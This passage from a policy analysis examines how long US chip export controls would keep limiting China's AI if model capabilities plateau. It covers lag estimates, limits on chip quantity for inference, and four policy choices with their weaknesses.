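The leaders' compute grows twice as fast as the buyer's, so the lag increases by log 2 / log 12, or 0.28 years, every year. The buyer still reaches the original target after 2.6 years, as before, but by then the leaders have advanced for another 2.6 years.

The efficiency figure is the least certain, so the table varies only that number. It uses the low and high ends of Epoch's range, Epoch's best guess, and the value of 3 used above.

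| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to catch up after a plateau | Lag at the start if compute still pays | Lag added each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 2.2 years | 0.33 years |
| 3 times | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 0.28 years |
| 10 times | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 0.19 years |
| 50 times | 1.0 years | 0.9 years | 0.13 years |

More efficient algorithms shorten the lag but never eliminate it, because the leaders can use them too. Even if efficiency improves 50-fold a year, the buyer slowly falls further behind as long as the leaders add chips faster and extra chips still help. The buyer closes the gap only if returns to compute level off or its own supply of chips grows faster than the leaders'.

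How long a control lasts also depends on why the leaders slow down. Suppose they stop adding compute because they run out of money or electricity, while better algorithms keep improving their models. The buyer then gains on them only through its own new chips, by a factor of 2 each year, and needs 6.6 years to catch up. A control would last much longer in that case than after a true plateau, although journalists might call both "the end of scaling".

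The model's starting lag of 1.9 years is much longer than the seven months that Epoch measured, mainly because the model assumes a 100-fold shortage of compute and Chinese companies face a smaller one. With the 11-fold compute difference between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5, efficiency gains of 10 times a year and frontier growth of 5 times a year, the model gives a starting lag of about seven and a half months. The close match is partly luck, because all three numbers are quite uncertain. The model also assumes that the buyer learns about every improvement immediately. Secrecy would lengthen the lag, and distillation would shorten it.

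### Access and quantity

After a plateau, a rival would have models as good as anyone's within a few years. In the 1990s, such parity would have ended the case for a control, because a weapons design is eventually finished. Engineers may run a simulation 2,000 times, but one adequate machine is enough if they can wait, and more machines only save time.

AI models are different because their owners want to keep running many copies of them. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 graphics chips to train but only a few to run. A few chips are enough for one copy, but running more copies takes more chips. Suppose a server with eight chips can run 100 agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. A military laboratory that wants 100 agents needs only one server, which a smuggler could bring in, but a country that wants a million agents needs 10,000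 servers, or 80,000 chips.

The number of chips also affects how good the answers are. The Institute for Progress notes that reasoning models can improve their results by using vast amounts of computing on a single task. A country that had to ration computing would therefore get worse answers from the same model than a country that didn't. Experiments for new models also need chips, and OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

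Chip controls could still limit how much AI a rival runs after they stop limiting how good that AI is. Whether this limit lasts would depend on how cheap models become to run and how many chips the rival can make.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, with better algorithms accounting for a factor of about 3. The rest comes from better hardware and economic forces such as competition, and a country that cannot buy the better hardware misses part of this gain. But better algorithms alone would cut the 80,000 chips in the example to about 3,000 in three years. If a rival has a fixed job in mind, a control on quantity therefore has the same weakness as the old computer limits, because it only delays the job by a few years.

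As AI has become cheaper, people have used it more. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. The Council on Foreign Relations says China's shortage of AI computing will get worse because demand there is growing exponentially too. If demand keeps growing this fast, the shortage could persist even if the quality of models plateaus.

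More efficient inference, meaning the running of finished models, also helps both sides equally. If both can run three times as many agents on each chip next year, the ratio of one side's agents to the other's stays the same. A rival might then have enough agents to analyze all its satellite photographs but still lose a contest in which each side searches for flaws in the other's software, because that contest depends on the ratio.

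China's own production is the greater threat to that ratio. Running models often depends on memory, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory to fall from 73 times Huawei's in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese factories increase production. Nvidia's chips will partly make up for this by doing more arithmetic with each gigabyte. The forecast still implies that limits on quantity would weaken within a few years, although an 11-fold shortage would remain serious for any country that wanted to use AI on a large scale.

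How much this shortage would matter depends on how capable AI was when it stopped improving. If it was still only a useful office assistant, a rival with fewer copies would mostly lose some economic growth. If it had already overtaken the best human researchers and hackers, the number of copies could determine which country advanced faster.

### What could governments do after a plateau?

Governments would have four main choices, and the old computer controls offer a precedent for most of them.

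| Choice | What it could still deny | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold for each chip | Only the fastest chips | Buyers can collect adequate chips in large numbers |
| Limit the total quantity | AI on a mass scale | Smuggling, domestic production and better efficiency |
| Control by user | American chips and cloud services for particular users | Users can hide their purpose or run an open-weight model |
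| Drop the limit | Nothing | Governments cannot take back chips after selling them |

Washington usually raised the threshold in the 1990s, which made sense when the machines below the new limit were already on sale everywhere. It would make sense again if Chinese factories could supply chips of the same quality in similar numbers. After a plateau without that supply, raising the threshold would give China the main thing the controls still denied it, which is a large amount of computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Those chips are two generations old, but together they could run a very large number of AI agents.

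A limit on quantity would fit better, but it has to cover a buyer's total supply. The existing limits on individual sites mainly hinder training. The Institute for Progress calculated that Chinese companies could stay within the American supercomputer rule by spreading 1.3 million H20s over about 500 data centers. That would be a poor way to train one model, but each center could still serve its own users well. The country allowances in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have dealt with this. Any new allowance should also count memory speed, which the institute has proposed adding to the chip thresholds.

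Officials would also have to keep lowering the allowance, whereas in the 1990s they kept raising the limits. If the useful work each chip can do triples every year, 50,000 H100s will do as much after three years as 1.35 million can do today. To keep the allowance's effect constant, officials would have to cut it by two-thirds each year, and it is hard to imagine allied buyers or Nvidia accepting that.

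Limits on training compute have the same problem. Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of stopping dangerous AI development, writes that they would have to lower such a limit as algorithms improved. If one consumer graphics card could eventually train a dangerous model, the approach would probably become unworkable. Efficiency has already weakened the American rule on renting chips abroad. A data center just below the rule's limit of about 760 H100s could do Kimi K2.5's final training run in a little over seven months. Developers can also get around a limit by changing their methods. According to Lorica, Anthropic has warned that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

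Chatham House prefers several layers of control, including checks on who uses frontier models through the cloud and limits on what they can ask and how often. These controls would not require officials to predict how powerful a chip will be in three years. They could stop a known weapons laboratory from renting a million agents from an American company, but would do little about users who can download a comparable model. If open-weight models trail by four months, checks on American cloud services delay access to a new capability by about four months, and after a plateau even that delay would disappear. Cloud users would also have the same reasons to lie about their work as the Russian institute that told Silicon Graphics its computers were for environmental science.

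Dropping the limit would free companies from licensing and restore sales that now go to Huawei. The government could instead work on defending against what rivals do with AI, much as GAO suggested for clusters in 2000. That would be the right choice if uncontrolled chips could already do every job that officials worried about. But the decision is nearly irreversible. Barnett argues of AI hardware in general that once it has spread widely, governments may never be able to locate it all again. Keeping a quantity limit two years too long would cost companies some sales, but officials could not undo the mistake of dropping it two years too early.

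A government that wanted to keep some control after a plateau would therefore do best to limit the total quantity of chips and check the largest users, and to review both measures as Chinese production grew. It would have to say which uses of AI it was trying to prevent, because some need far more chips than others. Huawei can already supply enough for a military project that needs a few thousand, but China would need many times what its factories can make to offer AI on the scale that American companies now do.
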